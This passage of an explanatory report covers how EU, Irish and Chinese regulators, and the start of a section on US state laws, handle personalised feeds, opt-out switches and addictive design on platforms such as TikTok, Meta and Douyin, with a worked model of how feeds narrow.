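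The Irish complaint is the most direct way to settle this for the whole EU. Coimisiún na Meán opened two investigations on 5 May 2026, one into Facebook and one into Instagram, 13 months after receiving the complaint. They concern Articles 27(3) and 25(1), and a breach could bring a fine of up to 6% of turnover, according to the regulator's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026). They do not cover Article 38, probably because only the Commission can enforce the DSA's extra duties for the largest platforms. Meta disagreed with any suggestion of a breach and said it had announced a non-profiling option in 2023, according to the Irish Examiner's *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over ‘dark patterns’*.

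In July Meta's American parent obtained permission from the Irish High Court to challenge both investigations. It argues that the regulator was wrong to investigate it because the Irish subsidiary is the only provider of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, according to Echo Live's *Facebook parent firm Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*. The argument does not address whether users can find or keep the chronological feed.

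Elon Musk and X Holdings had already made a similar argument against an Irish investigation into how X handles users' appeals. The High Court rejected their case in November 2026. The judge intended the decision as a "form of lead judgment" that would allow shorter rulings in the other cases, according to The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026), so Meta's challenge will probably fail too. But the judge also held that Musk and X Holdings could raise the same issues again if the investigation ends with a finding against them, as Irish Legal News' *High Court* explains. Meta could presumably do the same, so even a finding against it in Ireland might not change the feeds outside the Netherlands for some time.

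## Why did the European Commission turn from the opt-out to the design of the feed?

The Dutch orders help users who choose to leave the personalised feed, but they don't change the feed that opens by default. The European Commission has used Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA to challenge that default feed. In 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings about feed design, two against TikTok and one against Meta. By early December it had not fined any company over its feed or ordered any company to change it.

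According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok’s “addictive design” breaches the DSA*, the Commission opened its investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024, two days after the DSA began to apply in full. Its investigation of Meta followed in May. The Commission therefore did not try the opt-out first and then give up on it. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, quotes an official who said the latest TikTok case was "addressing a business model" built on engagement. The non-profiling option leaves that model unchanged for everyone who doesn't use it.

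### A duty to assess and reduce risks

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to identify and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning and use of their services, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, which may include changing the interface or the recommender system. Unlike the opt-out, these duties cover the default feed, so they apply even if a user never opens the settings.

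Neither article forbids a particular feature. A platform may keep autoplay, infinite scroll and a feed ranked by predicted engagement if it has properly assessed the risks and its countermeasures work. This flexibility lets the law cover features invented after it was written, but it makes enforcement slow. An inspector can check within minutes whether an app has a non-profiling option, but a case under Article 35 needs evidence that the feed does harm and that the platform's remedies fail. The Commission took about two years to reach its first findings against TikTok and Meta.

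### The findings on addictive design

On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "addictive design" breached the DSA, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. It said that constantly rewarding users with new content shifts their brains into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

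The Commission relied on TikTok's risk reports and internal data, published research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It said TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. It also found the existing safeguards weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls.

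The Commission wanted TikTok to change the basic design of its service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender system. It did not say how the recommender should change. A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said the company would challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

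The findings against Meta on 10 July concerned the same four features on Instagram and Facebook. The Commission said Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. It also said teenagers can easily dismiss even the time limits that Meta switches on for them by default.

The European Commission asked for more specific changes this time. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Meta may now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission had already made separate findings about children under 13, and it is still investigating rabbit holes on both apps.

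The criticism of the time limits is plausible, because a reminder that users can swipe away does little for someone who is scrolling compulsively. But neither announcement includes figures for how much time minors spend on these apps at night or how much less they would use an app without infinite scroll, so outsiders cannot yet judge how strong the evidence is.

### How repeated viewing becomes a rabbit hole

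The third case concerns what the feed shows, as well as how long people keep watching. The basic problem, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, is that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more similar content the feed recommends. Any feed ranked by predicted engagement tends to work this way. A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows how strong this effect can become.

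Suppose a quarter of the videos in Ines's feed are about weight loss. They worry her, and she watches 60% of them to the end, compared with 40% of all other videos. The app treats each completed view as a sign of interest, and it divides tomorrow's feed in proportion to today's completed views. If *s* is today's share of weight-loss videos, tomorrow's share is

*s*′ = 0.6*s* / (0.6*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*))

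The share of weight-loss videos in Ines's feed rises from 25% on the first day to 33% on the second, 43% on the third, 53% on the fourth and 85% on the eighth. Ines reacts to each kind of video as she did at the start. But the ratio of weight-loss videos to other videos grows by half every day, so a modest difference in what she finishes eventually fills most of her feed with weight-loss videos.

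The app records how long a person watches a video but not why, so someone who keeps watching out of distress sends the same signal as someone who enjoys it.

If Ines refreshes the feed, the share falls back to 25%, but a week later it is at 85% again. Tapping "not interested" lowers the scores of some videos, but each weight-loss video she finishes afterwards raises them again. Real feeds mix in unfamiliar topics and limit repetition, so they should narrow more slowly than this one and may stop narrowing early. The Commission had to find out whether real feeds narrow enough to do harm.

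### The findings on the For You feed

The Commission announced its findings on TikTok's "rabbit hole effect" on 6 November. According to Martin, investigators analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, from trends such as "what I eat in a day". Officials argued that such videos can be harmless individually but damaging when a user watches hundreds in a row.

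The Commission also concluded that TikTok's remedies do not work. It found that dispersion, TikTok's name for its technique of breaking up runs of similar videos, was ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and "not interested" stopped working after a while. The simple model above would produce the last two results.

The Commission wants TikTok to choose videos using explicit signals, meaning preferences that users state themselves, instead of implicit ones such as viewing time. In the example, Ines would then see more weight-loss videos only if she asked for them. This would change TikTok much more than a screen-time break would, because the For You feed depends heavily on what users watch. TikTok did not immediately respond to Martin's request for comment.

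In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) reports that TikTok had already acknowledged in its 2025 risk assessment that repeated exposure to "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when every video complies with the rules. TikTok rated the broader category that contains this risk as medium-high before its countermeasures and medium after them.

Isola's main objection is that TikTok's evidence does not support the lower rating. TikTok cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so the number of removals cannot show whether users still get a fifth video in a row on the same theme. For the controls that users operate themselves, TikTok reported how many people used them but not what effect they had.

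TikTok seems to have had a way to measure how much its changes reduced repeated exposure. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which showed that TikTok had withheld the changes from about 10% of its users, who served as a control group. US senators demanded answers from TikTok in August because the group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

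Officials said this was, to their knowledge, the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere, but China's internet regulator had opened a campaign against the misuse of algorithms two years earlier, which could count as a precedent.

### What the Commission has not yet decided

All three cases were still at the preliminary stage in early December 2026. After a company replies, the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. The Commission can then decide that the company has broken the law and fine it. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

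In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It has not fined X over its feed. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to remedy its breaches, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The plan appears to follow from the 2025 fine.

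A separate part of the X case covers the feed. In January 2026 the Commission widened its investigation to the risks of X's recommender system, including X's switch to a system based on its chatbot Grok. At the same time it opened an investigation into sexualised images that Grok had generated. On 3 December, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, still described the Grok investigation as an unfinished test of the law.

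The Commission fined X about 17 months after issuing its preliminary findings. At the same pace, it would decide the first TikTok case in July 2027, the Meta case in December 2027 and the For You case in April 2028. One case is a weak basis for a forecast, and the companies would probably appeal, which could add years.

### Is "less engagement-oriented" a standard a company can follow?

Julian Morgan makes the main legal argument against the Commission in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Under EU law, an authority may punish a company only for breaking a rule whose application the company could foresee. Articles 34 and 35 do not define addictive design and do not mention infinite scroll, autoplay or optimising for engagement. Morgan doubts that a company could have worked out from "assess and mitigate systemic risks" that it had to disable autoplay by default.

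The phrase "less engagement-oriented" is even harder to apply. When the app in the toy example cut the weight of a reply from 10 to 2, its feed arguably became less engagement-oriented, but a cut from 10 to 9 would also fit the phrase. The phrase does not specify which signals count as engagement or how large the change must be. Anyone can open the app and check whether autoplay is off, but there is no comparable check for this demand.

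The Commission still has a strong case, because it accuses Meta of assessing a risk badly and relying on measures that don't work, not of breaking a rule against engagement-oriented feeds. The change to the recommender is one example of a remedy. Article 34 expressly covers mental well-being and recommender systems, and recital 83 in the DSA's preamble mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions, so a platform that read the law in 2023 had good reason to expect questions about compulsive use. TikTok described the danger of repeated content in its own report, so it can hardly say that it could not foresee it.

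It also makes sense to define the duty by its result, because the platforms know their systems and can run experiments on them, so they are better placed than officials to find the least costly remedy. If the law banned a list of features, companies could replace them with new ones that have the same effect. EU competition law has used similarly general wording for decades, and companies pay large fines under it.

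Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri argue in Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026) that the Commission also doesn't have to show that users are clinically addicted. It is enough, they argue, that a design predictably undermines control for a meaningful proportion of users. But they concede that the DSA never defines well-being, which makes Article 34 hard to comply with and to enforce. They suggest measuring time spent and exposure to content, together with the effects on autonomy, health or social participation.

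The Commission therefore seems to have a stronger case on assessment than on mitigation. A company can tell whether it looked at the data on night-time use, but it cannot easily tell whether its measures are "effective" when nobody has said how much compulsive use, or how many similar videos in a row, would be acceptable. Courts may accept the general wording, but the Amazon judgment of 2025 gives companies little guidance on what it requires. Morgan notes that the judges declined to borrow the measurable criteria that financial regulators use for systemic risk.

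Article 35(3) lets the Commission close this gap by issuing guidelines on specific risks after a public consultation, but it has not done so for addictive design. In July 2025 it published more than 60 pages of guidelines on the separate duty to protect minors under Article 28, which also cover recommender systems (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). The November findings give companies somewhat clearer direction by separating explicit from implicit signals. But the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, so other platforms cannot run the same test on their own feeds.

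Morgan also argues that the findings work mainly as leverage and calls this approach "press-release governance". The Commission announces a detailed remedy years before any court can review it, and the company may redesign its app rather than face the legal costs and bad publicity. A settlement would give the Commission a visible success without a court testing whether the law allowed the demand.

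This criticism describes the incentives fairly but is less convincing as an account of the Commission's motives. The Commission has to send preliminary findings before any fine so that the company can defend itself, and a company may refuse to settle, as TikTok said it would. The criticism is stronger when it concerns other platforms, because a settlement with Meta would bind only Meta, and its competitors would have to infer their own duties from a press release.

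### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, five days after the For You findings, the Commission also published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act, which deals with addictive design directly. The proposal would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

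Article 17 of the proposal covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at EDRi, lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI as examples. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal objects that companies would mostly just have to provide an off switch. Personalised ranking is not among the examples, and the proposal's limits on profiling concern advertising and prices, so it may add little to the DSA on the personalised feed itself.

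The Commission considered requiring companies to disable attention-maximising features by default for everyone. It rejected this partly because it feared disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% favoured letting consumers opt in to such features.

That decision is awkward for the Commission's case against Meta, which asks for autoplay and infinite scroll to be off by default. Meta could argue that the Commission has found the measure too disruptive. The Commission could answer that the new law would bind every business that sells to consumers, including small ones, while Articles 34 and 35 apply only to the largest platforms, whose designs affect far more people. That answer is reasonable, but the Commission would have to show that the stricter measure is proportionate for Meta's apps.

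Other parts of the proposal could make opt-outs work better. Article 10 repeats the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces but applies it to all traders. It also drops the exception for practices that the GDPR covers, which Google could rely on in the YouTube case. A blacklist would ban repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. Another article would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

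In September the Commission proposed a stricter rule for children in the KIDS Act, which would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to them. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. The word "solely" leaves room for evasion, because a platform could add one explicit signal with a small weight and keep the rest of its formula.

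Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Meta and TikTok could cite this as evidence that the DSA did not already regulate such design, although legislators often spell out duties that existing law already imposes in general terms. Neither proposal is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on the Digital Fairness Act, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

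## What did China's recommendation algorithm rules change?

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022, require platforms to let users turn off personalised recommendations. Douyin, the Chinese app owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, had a switch by that month, and TikTok announced its EU version 17 months later. The rules also ban algorithms that get users addicted, make platforms promote content that the state approves of, and require many companies to register their algorithms with the authorities.

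### What the Provisions require

Four government departments issued the rules, known in English as the Provisions, on 31 December 2021. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, coordinates their enforcement. Stanford University hosts an English translation, DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

The Provisions cover much more than feeds. Article 2 lists algorithms that generate, personalise or rank content, filter search results, or dispatch work, so the rules cover video feeds, lists of trending searches and the software that assigns orders to delivery riders. They also apply to providers of any size, whereas the EU's opt-out requirement applies only to the largest platforms.

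Article 17 covers the off switch and gives companies two ways to comply. They can let users opt out of targeting based on their individual characteristics, or offer a "convenient option" to switch algorithmic recommendation off. In the toy example, the first route would let the app show Ines posts ranked by regional popularity. The second, read literally, would rule this out, because ranking is one of the technologies listed in Article 2. Since companies can choose either route, the easier one is effectively the minimum requirement.

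Under Article 17, if a user switches recommendations off, the company must stop providing them "immediately". The article does not specify how long that choice lasts or require the personalised feed to be off by default.

The same article gives users a right, absent from the DSA, to choose or delete the tags a platform uses to target them, such as "interested in climbing". Ines could delete "weight loss", keep "climbing" and still have a personalised feed. How much this would change depends on the software. In a system like X's, which represents users by numbers rather than readable labels, deleting a tag could leave the underlying pattern in place, and Ines might still see weight-loss videos.

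The other main duties vary in whether the Provisions attach a penalty of their own:

| Article | What the provider must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Not build models that lead users to addiction or excessive spending | Fine under the Provisions |
| 10 | Not record unlawful or harmful keywords as a user's interests or tags | Fine under the Provisions |
| 11 | Show content in line with "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, trending lists and pop-ups | Only under other laws |
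| 18 | Offer versions suited to minors, and not push harmful content at them or lead them to online addiction | Only under other laws |
| 20 | Protect the pay and rest of workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns | Only under other laws |
| 21 | Not charge unreasonably different prices because of a consumer's habits or preferences | Only under other laws |
| 24 | File the algorithm with the authorities, if the service can influence public opinion | Fine under the Provisions |

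The fines are small. If a company hides or omits the off switch, the authorities first issue a warning or public criticism and set a deadline to fix it. They impose a fine only if the company refuses or the case is serious. The minimum is 10,000 yuan and the maximum is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Feng puts Douyin's audience at more than 600 million people a day, so the largest fine would cost the company about one yuan for every 6,000 daily users. By comparison, the DSA's maximum is 6% of worldwide turnover.

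Two other powers matter more. In the same grave cases, the authorities must order the company to suspend "information updates" for a time, and a feed with no new posts would quickly lose its audience. Where other laws set penalties, those penalties take precedence. The Personal Information Protection Law, which Article 1 names as one of the legal bases of the Provisions, allows far higher fines.

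### User protection and control of opinion

Much of this resembles EU regulation. The European Commission reached its first preliminary finding on addictive design in 2026, four years after China's ban on addictive models took effect. But the Provisions also control what people read, often through the same articles that protect users.

Article 14 forbids companies to fake accounts, likes or comments, manipulate trending lists, or hide information. This benefits users because trending lists then reflect what people are actually looking for. The article also forbids using algorithms to influence online public opinion. Yet Article 11 requires platforms to set up "manual intervention" and to use the most visible parts of the app for content with mainstream values, so companies must still tilt trending lists for the state's purposes.

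The Provisions leave the method to the company. One simple way would be to add a bonus to the usual score:

score′(*u*, *p*) = score(*u*, *p*) + *m*(*p*)

Here *m*(*p*) is high for approved posts and zero for the rest. Suppose post B, the newspaper report that scored 0.15 in the toy example, came from a state newspaper and earned a bonus of 1. Its score would rise to 1.15, above the climbing video's 0.90. The bonus doesn't depend on the user, so Chinese users who switch off personalisation remove the company's predictions based on their behaviour from the score, but posts the state favours still get the bonus.

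The ban on harmful keywords in Article 10 works in a similar way. It could keep an app from recording that a teenager lingers on videos about self-harm or, just as easily, that a user is interested in a subject the authorities call harmful for political reasons.

Some changes between the August 2021 draft and the final text weakened protections for users, and others strengthened them. According to DigiChina's summary, the departments dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" but added a duty to protect older users from fraud. They also added a licence requirement for recommending news and a ban on algorithm-made fake news.

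The protective articles did more than provide cover for censorship. Sheehan and Du (2022), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, describe how food delivery workers shaped the rules, and the duties to workers later produced some of the most concrete results. Chinese supporters of the Provisions also don't necessarily see protecting people and controlling content as separate aims. Xiong Jie, an IT professional who welcomed the rules in the Chinese outlet Guancha, described using algorithms for good, in a single sentence, as upholding mainstream values, spreading "positive energy" and not inducing addiction.

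### Where the apps put the switch

Before the rules took effect, Angela Zhang, a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, told Quartz in January 2022 that they might change little. She said the rules only required an opt-out, most users would never learn of it, and apps often buried such options in their privacy settings.

TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, reported in March 2022 that Douyin, the search engine Baidu, the shopping app Taobao and the messaging app WeChat let users turn off personalised recommendations. Some apps also tried to persuade users to keep them on. WeChat, the food delivery company Meituan and its review site Dianping listed what personal information they collected and where they shared it.

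Xiong tested the switches on Taobao and on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and published the results in Guancha on 2 March 2022. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, translated the article as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. Even knowing what to look for, Xiong needed "a fair amount of time" to find the option in several major apps. The Provisions require companies to clearly inform users of their recommendation services, and Xiong doubted that a setting this hard to find met that requirement.

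Zhihu's feed got much worse after Xiong turned personalisation off. The "Select" page gained at most three new items a day. It kept showing answers from many days earlier, and sometimes showed the same item twice on the first screen. Posts from Zhihu's list of most popular topics never appeared there, although showing them required no personal data and they would have easily filled the page. Xiong suspected a deliberate "slowdown", meant to push people back to the personalised version.

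This was one person's rough count on one app, and it can't show what Zhihu intended. The company had under two months between the final text's publication and the start date, and its engineers may have removed the personalised posts without replacing them. Still, the popular list already existed, so a better page would have taken little work. Four years later, EDRi complained of much the same problem with YouTube's blank home page. Like the DSA, the Provisions set no minimum quality for the non-personalised alternative.

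Xiong proposed allowing personalised recommendations only after a user had expressly agreed to them. China did not adopt this requirement in the Provisions, and EU legislators had also rejected it.

WeChat had faced a similar complaint about ads rather than feeds. During the government's wider crackdown on technology companies, the Shanghai Consumer Council criticised the app for making personalised ads difficult to turn off, according to the South China Morning Post.

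At least on Douyin, users could still turn off personalized recommendations three years later. In May 2025, researchers at Peking University's Guanghua School of Management registered a trial of which messages would get people to do so, called *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (2025). The registration contains no results, but the trial makes sense only if the switch exists and people rarely use it without prompting. In *The Impact of Personalized Content Recommendation Close on Continuous Use Intention*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023) had already studied how turning off recommendations changes people's experience of a social media app and their wish to keep using it.

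### What companies file with the regulator

Services must file their algorithms if they have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which broadly means they can shape what many people think or help them organise. A company's record of harming users does not affect whether it must file.

A provider has ten working days from the launch of its service to submit:

- its name, the form of the service and the field in which it uses the algorithm;
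- the type of algorithm;
- a report in which the company assesses the algorithm itself;
- the text that it intends to publish.

If the documents are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to accept the filing, publish it and issue a number. The company must display that number in its app or on its website, with a link to the published information. Obtaining a number with false documents can lead to cancellation and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan.

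At least on paper, filing is a form of notification. Companies file after launch, and under Article 25 acceptance depends on whether the documents are complete, with no standard for the algorithm itself. However, the authorities can carry out security assessments at any time under Article 28 and order changes.

The public learns much less than the regulator. Companies write the published text themselves, and it only has to cover matters such as the algorithm's basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. The Provisions do not require them to publish the self-assessment report or the weights in the ranking formula.

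Companies must update a filing within ten working days if the information in it changes. But a company can cut the weight its feed gives to replies from 10 to 2 without changing its name, its field or the type of its algorithm, so the filing may remain formally correct while the feed changes considerably. The EU's yearly audits have the same weakness.

张, 闫 and 张 (2024), in *如何实现“黑箱”下的算法治理？*, a paper in a Chinese public administration journal, conclude that both filing and algorithmic transparency face difficulties, and propose testing feeds from the outside instead. They recorded platforms' recommendations from the user's side and compared them. They could measure the differences without access to the software, so they suggest that regulators run such tests on a large scale. Solarova and colleagues made a similar proposal for EU audits.

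The filing system has nonetheless become important well beyond feeds. Article 2 covers algorithms that generate content, so China could extend the duty to generative AI without a new registration scheme. Asia Growth Partners' *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*, a consultancy's guide, traces the filing duties in three later sets of rules back to this one. Those rules cover generative AI services, "deep synthesis" (images, sound, video and text that software creates or alters) and the labelling of AI-made content. A company that opens a chatbot to the public may therefore have to file it in the system that the CAC set up for recommendation algorithms. Such a duty is easy to extend because companies only have to describe what they have built, and the regulator does not have to define in advance what the software may do.

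### The campaign against information cocoons

More than two and a half years after the Provisions took effect, the same four departments ordered a special campaign to enforce rules on algorithms, part of a series of internet clean-ups called *Qinglang*, or "Clear and Bright". Their notice is dated 12 November 2024, according to 蔡's *清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a compliance guide by the law firm Guantao. The CAC announced the campaign on 24 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance* (2024).

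The rules targeted the "information cocoon", a term close to the European Commission's "rabbit hole", though it also covers narrow but harmless feeds. They also targeted manipulated trending lists, unfair treatment of gig workers and higher prices for loyal customers.

The notice came with a checklist, which 蔡 describes in detail. For cocoons and addiction, it covers how users choose their interests, how the platform manages their tags, whether its measures against addiction work, and how it protects personal information. Most of these points match duties that had applied since March 2022. The departments probably issued the checklist because companies were not meeting those duties.

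According to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* (2024), companies had to inspect and correct themselves by 31 December 2024, the authorities verified the results in January 2025, and a final assessment ended by 14 February. The first evidence about each algorithm therefore came from the company that ran it, as with the risk assessments under the DSA.

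Like the Provisions, the campaign had a double purpose. Li (2024), in *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies’ use of algorithms*, reports that its aims included making companies promote "healthy content" to protect children, the elderly and other vulnerable users. A broader feed helps someone stuck on one subject, and it also makes room for the content that Article 11 favours. In January 2025 the CAC opened a separate month-long clean-up of the internet for the Spring Festival, which according to 蔡 called for closer monitoring of algorithmic recommendation.

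Platforms responded with explanations and new controls. Douyin launched a website on how it recommends and moderates videos. There, Feng reports, the company denied that the app spies on users but acknowledged that people may feel watched when they search for pet food in one app and then see ads for it in another. Two other large companies, Kuaishou and Tencent, also took steps to explain their systems.

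*Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* (Dou, 2025) reports a second group of changes, which the CAC described in May 2025. Douyin users could now look through what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social network with a large shopping section, added an "Explore More" button that was supposed to get users out of an information cocoon with one tap. The CAC also credited Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili with improvements to user choice, diversity and transparency.

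Douyin's tool does more than an off switch because it lets people correct a personalised feed without giving it up. Xiaohongshu's button seems weaker. If it works like refreshing the feed, its effect would wear off within days, as in the model of Ines's weight-loss videos. Both tools depend on users noticing that their feed has narrowed and acting on it.

Nobody outside the companies seems to have published a test of either tool, so the best evidence on whether they work comes from the CAC. An official said that some features were still ineffective, that recommended content was of low quality, and that feeds fell short of public expectations. This admission is more believable than the improvements listed alongside it, because the regulator had an incentive to present its campaign as a success.

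The campaign was much faster than the European cases. Six months after the CAC's announcement, at least six large platforms had changed their products, while the Commission had not decided its TikTok cases after more than two and a half years. But the Commission has to hear the company's defence and justify any decision in court. The CAC did not publish evidence about individual platforms, and a Chinese company has much less chance of contesting an order it thinks is mistaken. As a result, outsiders know what the platforms added but very little about what was wrong with their feeds.

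The industry then wrote some of the requirements into a standard. The Internet Society of China's (中国互联网协会) *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), which specifies how platform companies should manage recommendation algorithms, took effect on 24 December 2025. Standards of this type are normally voluntary.

### Delivery apps and the "negative list"

In 2026 the CAC focused on apps for everyday services, such as food delivery, ride-hailing, online shopping and travel. In January it issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices that these platforms should avoid. On 3 February it summoned the companies to a meeting and demanded that they apply the list, according to Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026). Representatives of 19 major platforms attended, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026).

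The CAC published its first results on 8 May. According to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026), 14 platforms had carried out 63 measures and made 139 commitments. Most concerned prices and the treatment of workers, but some covered personalisation. For example, the travel site Qunar promised to strengthen how it obtains users' consent to personalised recommendations.

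*China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that several platforms promised not to assign orders based on a rider's or driver's gender, age or previous choices of orders. Platforms also promised not to charge people different prices for the same product, under identical conditions, because of their browsing history or purchasing power. The phrase "identical conditions" may leave a loophole, since a platform could send some customers a discount and argue that the conditions were no longer the same.

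The number of measures does not show how much they achieved, and the CAC probably overstates its influence. It listed the near-disappearance of late-delivery fines as progress made since January 2026. But Meituan had started to replace these fines in a December 2024 pilot in Quanzhou, and in August 2025 it promised to abolish them everywhere by the end of that year, according to *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了* (陆 and 陈, 2026). The first pilot began during the self-inspection stage of the 2024 campaign, so official pressure may well have contributed, but the negative list did not start the change.

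Under the new points system, Meituan deducts points for late deliveries and adds them for on-time ones. Riders whose score falls too low must take training or stop receiving orders for a while. On Taobao's delivery service, some riders start with 70 points, earn a bonus above 75 and lose at most two points for a late delivery. A rider with 76 points who arrives late once could drop to 74 and lose the bonus. Lateness can still cost riders money, though much less directly than before.

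The Communist Party and the trade unions have pursued similar changes. The party's Central Social Work Department said in September 2026 that a programme on platform algorithms had grown from eight major companies in 2025 to 25, plus local platforms. *中央社会工作部：开展平台算法综合治理，维护新就业群体合法权益* (沈, 2026) reports that, as a result, the delivery clock in some places now stops while a rider waits at a red light. In November the national trade union federation announced that 18 platforms had signed agreements on work rules and algorithms covering more than 25 million workers.

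*当平台算法学会“商量”，奔跑者才更有尊严* (王, 2026), a commentary in *National Business Daily*, convincingly explains why progress had been slow. Earlier official notices relied on platforms to run their own trials, without common standards or regular supervision, and whichever company changed first put itself at a disadvantage. The CAC described the same problem in May, criticising platforms for correcting faults selectively and refusing to act until their competitors had. Feeds create the same incentive. If Douyin made its recommendations less absorbing and Kuaishou did not, Douyin would probably lose viewing time to Kuaishou.

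The commentary also cautions that signing an agreement does not in itself change the prices, orders and appeal decisions that riders see on their phones. The agreements cover about 30% of China's 84 million workers in such jobs, and do not cover smaller platforms or subcontractors. In October the labour ministry proposed binding rules in a 54-article draft, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms* (2026).

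Late fines for delivery riders were easier to abolish than information cocoons, probably in part because the fines are easier to notice. A rider knows at once whether the app has deducted money, but someone whose feed has narrowed may not realize it and has no other feed to compare it with.

### Penalties

The CAC does not appear to have publicly fined any company for hiding its off switch or for worsening the feed users see after they use it. When the CAC reported the results of the negative list in May 2026, it said serious violations would be penalized, but Xinhua's report of the statement names no company that had been penalized.

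The CAC publicly punishes other breaches. In February 2026 it announced the outcome of investigations into several platforms that had spread AI-made content without the required labels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026). Yicai Global (2026) reports that in a campaign to get short videos properly labelled, the CAC removed more than 520,000 videos and penalised over 68,000 accounts between January and May. An official can spot a missing label by looking at a single video. Deciding whether a switch is hidden requires judging what counts as "convenient", and identifying a narrow feed requires data on many users over time.

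Companies had reason to follow the rules even though fines were small and public penalties few. The authorities can freeze an app's updates, and Chinese companies depend on the state's goodwill in many other ways, so a meeting with the regulator may be enough to get a new button built. It is less clear that such pressure can make the button useful, since Zhihu's switch led to a stale feed in March 2022.

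## What exactly do US state laws on addictive feeds forbid?

New York and California forbid platforms from showing an "addictive feed" to users under 18 unless a parent consents. New York's governor signed the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act in June 2024, and California's governor signed Senate Bill 976 (SB 976) three months later. For users under 18, these laws are stricter than the rules in China and the EU, where platforms may show a personalised feed to anyone who hasn't switched it off.

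Both laws define an addictive feed by the data that the software uses to choose posts, and neither definition mentions addiction, compulsive use or time spent. The label is therefore a poor guide to what the laws cover. A feed that used a pupil's history to pick maths videos posted by other users would be "addictive", but an endless stream of the country's most-watched clips would not. CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, argued in its comments on New York's draft rules that calling customised feeds "addictive" does not free the state from the limits on regulating speech.

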